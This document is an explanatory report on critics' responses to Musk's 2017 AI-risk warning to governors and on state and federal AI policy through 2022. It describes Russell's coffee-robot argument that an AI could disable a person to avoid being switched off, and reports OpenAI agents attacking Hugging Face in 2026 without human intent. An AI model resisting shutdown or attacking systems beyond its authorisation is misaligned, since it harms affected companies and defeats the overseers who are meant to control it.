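Several critics challenged Musk's credentials. He had told the governors that he had exposure to the most cutting-edge AI. David Ha, a researcher at Google, tweeted that he had access to it too and was "not impressed at all by it", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*. Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer who had run MIT's AI laboratory, told an audience at MIT on 17 July that people who gave such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence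 themselves". Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* also reported his remark that researchers knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product. The writer Martin Ford similarly noted in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) that none of the prominent public figures giving these warnings was an AI expert.

This was a fair reason to check Musk's technical claims, but it no longer justifies dismissing the fear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, now both warn that people could lose control of advanced AI. LeCun still disagrees. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that Hinton has a higher opinion than he does of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and had suddenly decided that superintelligent machines were something to worry about. Ha later co-founded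 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that in 2024 released a system meant to do AI research by itself. He seems more impressed by AI now, though that doesn't mean he is afraid of it.

### Is the danger too far away?

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, said most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed expected it to take at least 50 years for machines to become as smart as humans. "So this is not a problem that needs immediate attention," he said in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*.

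The survey is in Walsh (2017), *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. In January and February 2017 he asked authors from two leading AI conferences, a group of robotics experts and readers of a news site, The Conversation, when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were:

| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
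|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh overstated his result slightly, since the experts' dates for a 50% chance were 44 and 48 years away. Their dates for a 90% chance are shaky, because the questionnaire offered no specific date later than 2100.

The dates for a 10% chance matter most for Musk's argument, because he wanted to act early in case government got no second chance. These fairly sceptical experts saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, published in May 2017 by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Multiplying the two figures gives a 1-in-200 chance of an extremely bad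 outcome from machines built by 2035. This estimate is crude, since the surveys asked different people and defined human-level AI differently, but a risk of that size would still have deserved some attention in 2017.

Walsh was also calm because he expected researchers to develop the necessary safeguards in time. But Musk's concern had helped pay for that work, since his $10 million gift funded some of the researchers. They still have a lot to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's own controls didn't stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face.

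Ford was more sympathetic to Musk. He told Discover that the concerns were legitimate but involved developments probably at least 30 to 50 years away, "and perhaps much more". He opposed immediate regulation, mainly because of competition with China.

The results of these surveys depend heavily on who answers. Walsh points out that an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, predicted an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, but 72 of its 170 respondents were at a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Eighty replied, including Hinton and Brooks. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected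 it later than that, and 25% said it would never happen.

Etzioni published these results under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. But he had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Three-quarters thought it would arrive eventually.

Experts have since brought their forecasts forward. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for an even chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its survey the year before. But when it asked a similar-sounding question, about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2116. The gap between these answers is a reason not to put much weight on any one date.

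In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, which is 33 years after Musk's speech and near the early end of Ford's range. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

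Ford's dates therefore still look reasonable, but they were never a good reason to do nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage, though few people would call them AGI. Governments also need time to set up an agency, and a danger that is probably 30 years away could arrive in 10.

In an essay on his website dated 2 September, Brooks (2017) argued that AGI was remote. He wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, so AI was a long way from improving its own code. He thought that AGI was possible in principle but that people might not be smart enough to build it.

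His remark about code was reasonable in 2017 but is false now that AI writes so much working software. Some researchers expect AI to take over much larger parts of AI research. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that, under some tentative extrapolations, AI would be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Even then, AI might not improve explosively. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. If four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test, their progress looks explosive, but on a scale that counts doublings they score 0, 1, 2 and 3. This is a good reason to distrust dramatic graphs, but a regulator can't use it to judge how much harm the fourth machine could do.

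Brooks is no less sceptical now. The blog post *Best thing I read this week* (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI "could be 300 years away". He compared today's researchers to Newton, who failed at alchemy because turning one element into another requires nuclear physics, which was unknown in his time. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* reports that Brooks considers large language models masterful bullshitters. *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks predicted the slow progress of physical robots better than Musk did, but was worse at predicting what software would be able to do.

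### Did the warning distract from present harms?

Etzioni told Discover that Musk's "obsession" with existential risk distracted from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and the president of the AAAI, told Inverse that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate. He accepted that a few people should think about superintelligence, however far-fetched.

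The researchers who objected were right that nearer-term problems were serious. The experts in Walsh's survey thought automation would threaten about 30 of 70 listed occupations within two decades. Those 70 were not a representative sample of the economy, but even researchers who thought human-level AI was far away expected a lot of disruption.

Jobs and weapons were poor examples of what Musk was ignoring, though. He told the governors that robots would cause a lot of job disruption, and a month later he signed the letter on autonomous weapons. Etzioni also benefited from the attention Musk was getting. In October he began a lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017), with Musk's warning.

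Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

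That is good evidence against the objection when applied to the public, but weaker evidence for legislators, who have limited time for hearings and may well drop one bill to make time for another.

Kambhampati also cited the White House's 2016 report on AI. According to Inverse, he said that it left out "the super-intelligence worries that seem to animate Mr. Musk" because they weren't a valid concern. This is wrong, because the National Science and Technology Council discussed the danger in the report, including the risk of extinction, and noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it. Kambhampati could fairly have cited the Council's advice that these fears should have little impact on current policy.

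His own association had also taken a more mixed position than he did. In a 2016 submission to the White House for the AAAI, Stephen Smith said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. But the excerpts that MIRI published also give some support to Musk's position. In them, Smith called research on making AI safer urgent and warned that AI could make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people could monitor. He suggested that government consider whether to limit that speed and scale in some settings so that people could keep control.

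### Does AI create any new threats?

François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher at Google, tweeted the day after the speech that AI "makes a few existing threats worse", and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. This was more careful than most of the replies, and much of what has happened since fits it. For example, criminals and spies now use AI to help them break into computers, which they were doing long before they had it.

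But an old threat can become bad enough to need new rules. People had killed one another with explosives for centuries before the atomic bomb, and governments still wrote new laws for nuclear weapons.

The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to describe as an old threat made worse. Breaking into a company's computers is an old crime, but somebody has always chosen to commit it, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Chollet had reason to be unsure in 2017, but there is now at least one good candidate for a new threat, which is serious harm that no person intended, caused by software that can plan and adapt.

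### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, thought people were projecting human nature onto machines. According to KPBS, he told NPR that the "desire to dominate socially is not correlated with intelligence" but with testosterone, which AI systems won't have. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) develops the point, arguing that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it want to dominate others.

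This is a good reply to films about robots that hate people, but it doesn't answer Musk's example of an AI that starts a war to raise the value of a stock portfolio, because that AI isn't trying to dominate anybody. The general worry is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to get more resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal.

*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a 2019 online argument in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this worry to LeCun. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot can press a button that disables that person.

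Suppose the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So it presses the button, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun replied, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that this would matter only if people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them foolish goals without safeguards. The designers in the example could easily fix the problem by subtracting 0.05 from the reward for pressing the button. Pressing it would then bring only 0.95, and the robot would leave it alone. But this fix requires the designers to think of the button beforehand. If the robot could also lock the kitchen door to keep the person out, it would do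 so unless someone had set a penalty for that too.

The example is also very artificial, because real AI systems don't calculate the best possible action and their designers can train them to respect many limits. Russell showed that a machine can have a reason to resist people without having a drive for power, but not that real machines will resist them.

Other critics doubted that a very intelligent machine would misunderstand what people wanted. Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals would understand the problems it was causing for people. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told Discover that "machine values are human values". But a machine can understand that people would object and carry on anyway. And although its goals come from people, they may not be the goals people intended.

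The attack on Hugging Face supports LeCun's view of motives but not his view of safeguards. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents wanted to dominate anyone. But the attack came close to the combination of clever designers and poor safeguards that LeCun had found implausible, although the machines weren't superintelligent.

LeCun has not changed his mind. In Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he called the idea of AI as an existential risk "preposterous" and repeated that the smartest people don't want to dominate others. Perrigo replied that the people who end up in power are those who do want to dominate. Similarly, if companies build thousands of AI systems and only a few seek power, those few could still do most of the harm.

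LeCun also remains doubtful about the technology. Three months before Musk's speech, he told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were decades away from human-level machines (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He may be right about that, but systems built on these models can already break into computers.

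### Was there anything to regulate?

Brooks suggested regulating AI that was already in use. "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on [Musk's] Teslas," he said at MIT, according to Axios. A driver had died while using that system the year before, whereas nobody knew how to build AGI. In his September essay, Brooks complained that people who feared AGI could attribute any power they liked to it, because its properties were completely unknown.

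The remark about Tesla was a jab at Musk but also sensible advice. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States after federal regulators found that its Autopilot system did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention.

The best answer to Brooks is Musk's proposal that government start by studying AI. Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, published an article that summer arguing that existential risk did not justify regulating AI development. A response in *Eyes on AI*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, agreed with them but argued, much as Musk had, that somebody still needed to monitor scientific discoveries.

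Brooks's objection has also weakened. A regulator in 2017 would have had to guess which research might lead to dangerous AI, but one in 2026 could start by asking AI companies how they had tested their most capable models.

The critics disagreed with one another about regulation almost as much as they disagreed with Musk about the danger. Walsh told Discover that Musk was right about one thing, that government needed to start regulating AI now. But he wanted rules for "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, the collection of personal data and the distortion of political debate. He doubted that the big technology companies could regulate themselves, and said he would be immensely worried if some, such as Google and Facebook, hadn't been broken up in 20 years. Breaking them up would be a bigger intervention than anything Musk had suggested to the governors,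 apart from the pause.

Etzioni argued the opposite in the same article. He wanted better public education instead of a new regulatory body, and said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He also proposed research on "AI guardians", which would monitor other AI systems to help make sure they obeyed the law.

Yet on 1 September he published *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* in the New York Times. Design World lists the article's three rules. An AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to the person operating it. It must clearly disclose that it is not human. It cannot keep or pass on confidential information without the explicit approval of whoever provided it.

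This probably wasn't a change of mind, though it looks like one. Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017) notes that he had suggested the same update in a TED talk the previous year. He seems to have opposed a new agency and limits on research but favored rules about how people use AI. Brooks called his proposals "rather sensible" for the same reason.

Etzioni's rules would help with ordinary harms but do little about Musk's fear. In the portfolio example, the investor would be legally responsible for an AI that hacked an airline and started a war. That might encourage other investors to be careful, but prosecutors could act only after the war had begun. Hibbard (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an unpublished letter to the newspaper, thought the rule on confidential information mattered most, but saw a difficulty with it because AI would need to know a great deal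 about people to be useful to them.

### Who was missing from the argument?

Discover, Inverse, Futurism and Axios quoted no AI researchers who shared Musk's fear, though there were some they could have asked. In January, Musk had discussed superintelligence on a panel at Asilomar with Russell, Bostrom, the AI researcher Bart Selman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The panel also included the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was optimistic, but Russell and Bostrom had been warning about the problem for years.

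The main published defense of Musk's proposal came from the Future of Life Institute. Two of its three authors, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, were physicists, so the defense did little to answer the complaint that only outsiders were worried. Aguirre and colleagues pointed out that more than 1,200 AI researchers had signed the Asilomar principles, which called for planning in proportion to the expected impact of catastrophic risks. The signatures aren't strong evidence that those researchers agreed with Musk, because someone who thought the expected impact was tiny could also have signed.

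The survey that Grace and her colleagues had published in May was better evidence of researchers' views. Of the machine-learning researchers surveyed, 48% said society should give higher priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% said lower. A governor who read the news that week for a second opinion would not have learned that the field was so divided.

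## What did the states do about advanced AI risk from 2017 to 2022?

In the five years after Musk spoke to the governors, no state passed a binding law on advanced AI risk, meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems. California came closest in 2018, when its legislature passed a nonbinding resolution that endorsed planning for catastrophic and existential risks. Several states set up bodies to study AI, which resembles Musk's first request, but these mostly looked at jobs, the economy and how government should use the technology.

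### Did Hickenlooper's group of governors ever form?

Three days after the session, John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested in an NPR interview, published by KPBS, that several governors from both parties work through possible solutions to the problem together, as they were then trying to do with health care. He thought governors were suited to this because they often have to carry out whatever solution is adopted.

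The health care group produced a plan to steady the insurance market, which eight governors, including Hickenlooper and Sandoval, sent to congressional leaders at the end of August 2017. There is no sign that a similar group on AI ever formed. Colorado also does not appear to have set up an AI commission before Hickenlooper left office in January 2019, though he could have appointed one without waiting for the legislature.

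The governors had more reason to focus on health care than on AI. Congress was fighting over health insurance that summer and the states stood to lose a lot of federal money, whereas nobody was waiting for the governors' position on AI. They also had several health care proposals to choose between, while Musk had left Hickenlooper with only one idea, an agency, which would presumably have been federal.

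Hickenlooper returned to the subject as a US senator. In February 2024 he told a conference at the University of Colorado's law school that AI had reached a "historic inflection point", according to Axios' *Colorado leaders want a crackdown on AI and deepfakes* (2024). His plan included auditing standards for AI, a national privacy law and training for workers, according to a Politico summary that his office reproduced. Audits could give government some of the insight Musk had wanted. But ChatGPT had made AI a common subject in Congress by then, so Hickenlooper could have taken it up without Musk's warning in Providence.

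The National Governors Association eventually set up a group much like the one Musk had described, but focused on jobs. The Working Group on AI & the Future of Work includes Arizona, which has a Democratic governor, and Georgia, which has a Republican one. The association plans to release the group's roadmap in December 2026.

### What the governors' association worked on instead

Sandoval had already chosen new technology in energy and transportation as the subject for his year as the association's chair, and he kept to it, although that year was the obvious chance for the association to follow up on Musk's warning.

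His first large event was the National Governors Association's *Energy Innovation Summit*, held in Denver on 4 and 5 October 2017 for governors' advisers. Hickenlooper welcomed the guests and spoke on a panel about staying ahead of energy innovation. Hickenlooper may have mentioned Musk's warning, but the agenda lists no session on AI. The advisers heard about batteries, smart meters, customer data and new kinds of electric utility.

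One session was about cybersecurity, which was somewhat relevant to Hickenlooper's fears. He had told NPR that a very capable AI might turn off a city's electricity. Protecting a grid against human hackers also gives some protection against an AI that hacks, so states could reduce this danger without deciding whether Musk was right.

The National Governors Association then held its *Transportation Innovation Summit* from 9 to 12 January 2018 in Henderson, Nevada, and partly at the consumer electronics show in nearby Las Vegas. Uber, Lyft, Waymo and Amazon sent speakers, and guests could ride in a self-driving shuttle. The summit presented AI as a product that states might want on their roads. The agenda included a session on protecting the public while promoting innovation, with speakers from Michigan's transportation department and the insurer State Farm, and another on the jobs of the future,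 but nothing on advanced AI risk.

The association said both summits were about "proactive measures". Musk had also used the word "proactive" in Providence, about regulation, but the association mostly meant training workers, updating old regulations and upgrading networks to prepare for technologies it welcomed.

Sandoval's initiative ended at the association's 2018 summer meeting in Santa Fe with two policy roadmaps, one on energy and one on transportation. He said he had wanted an initiative that "looked to the future with confidence". The National Governors Association's *NGA Releases Roadmaps for Governors on Transportation and Energy Innovation* (2018) lists seven strategies that both roadmaps examined. Six had been on the Denver summit's list nine months earlier, and the seventh was finding money for new technology. The announcement doesn't mention AI by name, though it covers self-driving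 cars and drones. It also warns that states could lose a lot of the gasoline tax money that pays for their roads.

*Governors Staying Ahead of the Transportation Innovation Curve*, the transportation roadmap, advises governors in its abstract to prepare for a "smooth transition" to vehicles that are more autonomous, connected, electric and shared. Musk would have agreed with most of this. He had begun his session by telling the governors to keep their rules up to date and avoid accidentally blocking innovation, and the roadmaps gave similar advice. Sandoval had planned the initiative before Musk spoke, so the similarity does not seem to come from Musk's influence.

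The association did take up AI elsewhere. In 2018 it created a technology policy office, NGA Future, under Timothy Blute, who had helped run McAuliffe's cybersecurity initiative. According to Route Fifty (2018), a news site for state and local officials, the office began with a roundtable in February and chose four subjects: financial technology, 3D printing, internet-connected devices, and the effects of AI and automation.

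Blute said the office would give governors "a little insight" into new technology. Musk had also used the word "insight", but he wanted government to find out what AI developers were doing. Blute wanted to make sure governors knew what automation meant and which policies they could use to prepare for it, and he was most interested in how robotics and automation would change work. He attributed the new office to governors' growing interest in innovation over the previous couple of years, and the published interview doesn't mention Musk.

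NGA Future also focused on technologies likely to cause disruption within three to five years, a sensible limit for an office serving governors, most of whom have four-year terms. This limit excluded Musk's main concern, because the experts in Walsh's survey saw little chance of human-level AI that soon.

The office planned workshops for state policymakers with the World Economic Forum. The National Governors Association scheduled one for the Santa Fe meeting and another for San Francisco that fall. Sessions in Santa Fe taught governors about automation and robotics and how they would "fuel economic growth", according to the association's *Innovation, International Cooperation and the Future of Work Take Center Stage* (2018). Sandoval then announced the association's next technology project, Smarter States, Smarter Communities.

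### Vermont studies whether to regulate

Vermont created a task force on AI less than a year after Musk's speech. Brian Cina, a first-term member of the Vermont House from Burlington, had already proposed the idea in a bill, H.378, in early 2017, months before the governors met in Providence.

According to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, he originally proposed a commission that would write a code of ethics for AI research, work on a test for whether a machine had become conscious, look for ways to make government more efficient, and promote Vermont as a haven for ethical AI development. The state Republican Party's executive director said the bill gave him "I, Robot flashbacks". Josh Bongard, an AI researcher at the University of Vermont, thought AI policy was worth studying but saw no need to worry about human-level machines anytime soon, though he added that advances in AI had surprised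 people before.

Cina told the paper that it would be best to "get ahead of the curve", and Sandoval later gave his initiative almost the same name. There is no reason to think either man got the phrase from the other. People who worry about new technology tend to use the same few expressions.

The Vermont Legislature didn't hold hearings on the bill until the following year. Its *An act relating to the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018) lists the first hearing on 24 January 2018, six months after Musk's speech. The speech could have encouraged legislators to take up the bill, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

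By March 2018, Cina's bill had become more modest and proposed a task force that would study AI for a year. Cina said the state needed to learn more before trying to attract developers. The risks he mentioned to VTDigger (2018) were surveillance, mass data collection and violence, and the article doesn't mention Musk. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, who sat on the committee that considered the bill, said, "we need to know whether we need to be regulating." Musk had also told Ducey that learning should come first, but Musk had no doubt that regulation would follow.

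The committee's witnesses included a student named Milo Cress, Bongard, and Bruce Duncan, whose foundation had built a talking robot meant to simulate a mind from a person's memories and attitudes. Duncan wanted legislators to lead a debate on how to build trust in AI and "prevent drastic failures". The state transportation agency asked the committee for a law on testing self-driving cars. When the bill reached the Senate, Vermont Public's *Can We Legislate Against Our Artificial Intelligence Fears?* (2018) described it as a response to worries about how invasive AI was becoming.

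On 21 May 2018, Governor Phil Scott signed the bill, which created a body to study whether to regulate AI. He had heard Musk's warning in Providence, where he asked Musk about putting solar panels on cars. His signing of the bill is the closest link between the session and anything a state did in these years, but there is no evidence that he signed it because of Musk.

The task force had 14 members and met monthly from September 2018. It published its report in January 2020 and recommended a code of ethics and a permanent commission. According to StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’*, members thought that regulating the technology itself would have unintended consequences. None of the task force's main recommendations was about people losing control of AI.

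Musk had told the governors that people would be "extremely afraid" once government understood AI. Vermont's task force studied AI for 16 months and seems to have been fairly calm about it at the end, but this isn't a fair test of his prediction. The law was meant to help Vermont understand AI being developed or used in the state. The task force could not compel a laboratory in London or San Francisco to reveal anything, so it may have known very little about the systems that worried Musk.

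The permanent commission took longer. A bill to create one went to a House committee on 11 February 2020 and died there, according to LegiScan's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Commission and code of ethics* (2020). The pandemic shut the statehouse a month later, which probably hurt the bill's chances. *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission* (Maruri, 2022) described a new attempt, this time for a commission to oversee how state agencies used AI. A law passed in May 2022 created an AI division within the state's technology agency, an advisory council and an inventory of the state's automated systems, but this gave Vermont insight only into the AI that the state itself used.

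### California endorses the Asilomar principles

California's legislature addressed existential risk through Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which supports the 23 Asilomar principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy (California Legislature, *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018). Kevin Kiley, a Republican assemblyman, introduced the resolution on 5 April 2018. It passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August (Plural Policy, *ACR 215*, 2018).

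Many of the principles concern ordinary matters such as privacy and research funding, but the last few are about the kind of AI that Musk feared. They warn against assuming an upper limit on what future AI can do. They also call on developers to put strict safety and control measures on any AI designed to improve itself in a way that could lead to rapid progress, and to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

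Under another principle, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. This addresses the race that Musk described to the governors, but he wanted a regulator to slow every company down, and a principle that only calls for cooperation can't do that.

The resolution wasn't binding, so a company in California could ignore the principles without breaking the law. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the endorsement historic but acknowledged that the principles didn't establish enforceable policies.

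This probably helps explain why the resolution was so popular. It had 73 sponsors in a 120-member legislature, and the Senate supported it unanimously. CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists six minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor and five on the Senate floor, after somewhat longer committee hearings. A legislator could vote for it without spending money or annoying any company, so the vote is weak evidence of how the same people would have voted on a binding rule. More than six years later, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators were considering a virtually identical measure to express their continued support.

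Musk was connected to this resolution through the Future of Life Institute, which had led the creation of the principles and publicly thanked Kiley for "leading the charge". Musk had funded the institute and endorsed the principles before he went to Providence. The institute's *FLI August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed him with Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and more than 3,800 other supporters. The legislature could easily have passed the same resolution even if he had never spoken to the governors.

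California's other early effort was more typical of what states were doing. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state agency that investigates how well California's government works, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California* in November 2018. The report mainly covered how the state could use AI, prepare its workers and share in the economic benefits.

### Other commissions and the count of bills

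New York and Alabama both created AI commissions in 2019. New York's had the more relevant task of studying how to regulate AI, robotics and automation. Its subjects included who should be liable when an AI breaks the law, how automation would affect jobs, how AI handles confidential information, and whether the state should restrict some uses. Liability might discourage careless developers, but like Etzioni's rules, it would come too late if a disaster killed everyone.

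Alabama's commission focused more on growth, advising the state on how AI could help industries, schools and government. The legislature followed it in 2021 with a permanent advisory council on advanced technology. Neither state specifically asked its commission to investigate existential risk. Both set up their commissions two years after Musk's speech, when other states and the federal government had already taken an interest in AI for their own reasons.

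The National Conference of State Legislatures found that general AI bills or resolutions were introduced in at least 17 states in both 2021 and 2022. Four states enacted such measures each year. These figures understate total legislative activity on AI because they exclude most measures on a single technology, such as self-driving cars or facial recognition.

In 2021, Colorado restricted insurers' use of algorithms and outside data that unfairly discriminated against customers. Illinois amended its law on employers that use AI to analyze video interviews, and Mississippi added AI to a school computer science curriculum. The 2022 measures, including the Vermont law and a Washington study of automated decisions by state agencies, were largely about government's own use of AI.

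States could also write binding rules when they had a particular harm in mind. In 2018 California made it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law was relevant to one part of Musk's war scenario, in which an AI spreads false information. But it applied to people who used bots to deceive, while Musk had imagined an AI deceiving people without being told to.

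Legislators could find voters who had lost a job or paid too much for insurance, but superintelligence had not yet harmed anyone. Musk had predicted this difficulty, saying people wouldn't know how to react until robots were killing people in the street. At the end of 2022, no state required the companies building the most capable AI to report what they were working on.

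## What did the federal government do about advanced AI risk from 2017 to 2022?

Federal officials paid much more attention to AI in the five years after Musk's speech, mostly because of jobs, economic growth and competition with China. They did not require the companies building the most advanced AI to report on their work, and no agency gained the power to make those companies pause. In December 2022 Congress told the government to study the risk of human extinction from any cause, not just AI.

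On 18 July 2017, three days after Musk spoke, General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the US military, told a Senate committee that it was not reasonable "to put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He was answering Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, who had asked about a 2012 Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. The remark could be mistaken for a response to Musk, whose speech Common Dreams (2017) mentioned in its report on the hearing.

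### A committee that Congress never created

On 12 December 2017, members of both parties introduced a bill that resembled Musk's first request. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2017), or FUTURE of AI Act, would have told the secretary of commerce to set up an advisory committee on AI. The committee's 19 voting members, drawn from universities, business, civil society and labor groups, would have had 540 days to report, and the secretary another 90 to respond. Even if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, Congress might not have received the secretary's advice until September 2019.

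The committee was supposed to learn about AI before anyone wrote new rules, as Musk had suggested. The bill would have let it hold hearings and take testimony but did not list a power to make companies answer questions, so the committee might have learned little about what they wanted to keep secret.

The bill did mention AGI, which it defined as a "notional future" system that could match people in emotional and social behavior as well as in thinking. This was stricter than the definition in the White House's 2016 report, which required only cognitive ability. An AI that was better than any person at science and hacking but didn't understand emotions would not have counted as AGI under the bill. This matters because Musk's hypothetical AI needed no emotions to start a war, though the committee could have revised the definition.

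The committee's job also formally included AGI, but the bill did not explain why AGI might be a concern. Its 12 specific subjects for study included investment, jobs, bias and privacy. None was about people losing control of AI. The closest was whether AI would outpace consumer protection laws. A thirteenth item let the committee study anything else it thought appropriate.

The sponsors' reasons were mostly economic. In the announcement from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), Representative John Delaney of Maryland said it was time to "get proactive" on AI, but he compared it to the steam engine and expected its effect to be positive overall. The announcement doesn't mention Musk, and Delaney had already launched a congressional caucus on AI in May 2017, two months before the governors met.

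Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a lawyer's commentary, called the bill's distinction between AGI and narrow AI (which handles particular tasks such as translation) "nice but unnecessary", because AGI was not going to happen any time soon. Congress seems to have felt no urgency about either kind. The House version had eight cosponsors but did not advance after 22 May 2018, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017). LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead.

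A defense law that President Trump signed in August 2018 used almost the same five-part definition of AI as the bill, but left out the bill's definition of AGI.

### "When does Skynet go online?"

On the day the bill was introduced, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the commercial uses of AI. The hearing record, *Digital Decision-Making* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2019), is a good guide to what worried senators five months after Musk's speech. Tom Udall of New Mexico asked about "Grinch bots", programs that bought up popular Christmas toys for resale at higher prices. Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked about a smart baby monitor. Others asked about jobs, farming and self-driving cars.

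Ted Cruz of Texas brought up Musk's fear. He said that Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced concerns about general AI, and quoted Musk's phrase "Summoning the demon". Then he asked how worried people should be, or "when does Skynet go online?", and the room laughed. Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Cruz cited a remark Musk made in 2014 rather than anything he told the governors. Senators had also cited Musk before he spoke in Providence. At an earlier Senate hearing on AI, Bill Nelson of Florida repeated Musk's prediction that robots would take many jobs, as Tonya Riley reported for Inverse. So a mention of Musk by a member of Congress after July 2017 does not by itself show that the speech had any effect.

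Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Obama's White House, answered, "Hopefully never." He said that virtually everyone agreed such scenarios were far in the future, and that the people most involved in AI research tended to be the most sceptical about them. He described today's risks as "baby versions" of those general AI would bring, so policies that made sense now would also be good practice for later.

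A weakness of this argument is that Felten's policy would have given the government almost no practice at overseeing AI developers themselves. He wanted existing agencies to adapt their rules, as the Department of Transportation was doing for self-driving cars. That works once AI is in a car or a drone, but it doesn't help with a powerful system that a laboratory is still testing, because no agency is responsible for overseeing such systems.

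Dario Gil of IBM agreed that policy should not depend on general AI. He told Cruz that most people in the field would say it was at least 20 years away, then added that this was scientists' code for "we just don't know". That admission weakened the reassurance, because researchers who didn't know when general AI would arrive couldn't be sure it would take 20 years. Musk's argument for acting early depended on this kind of uncertainty.

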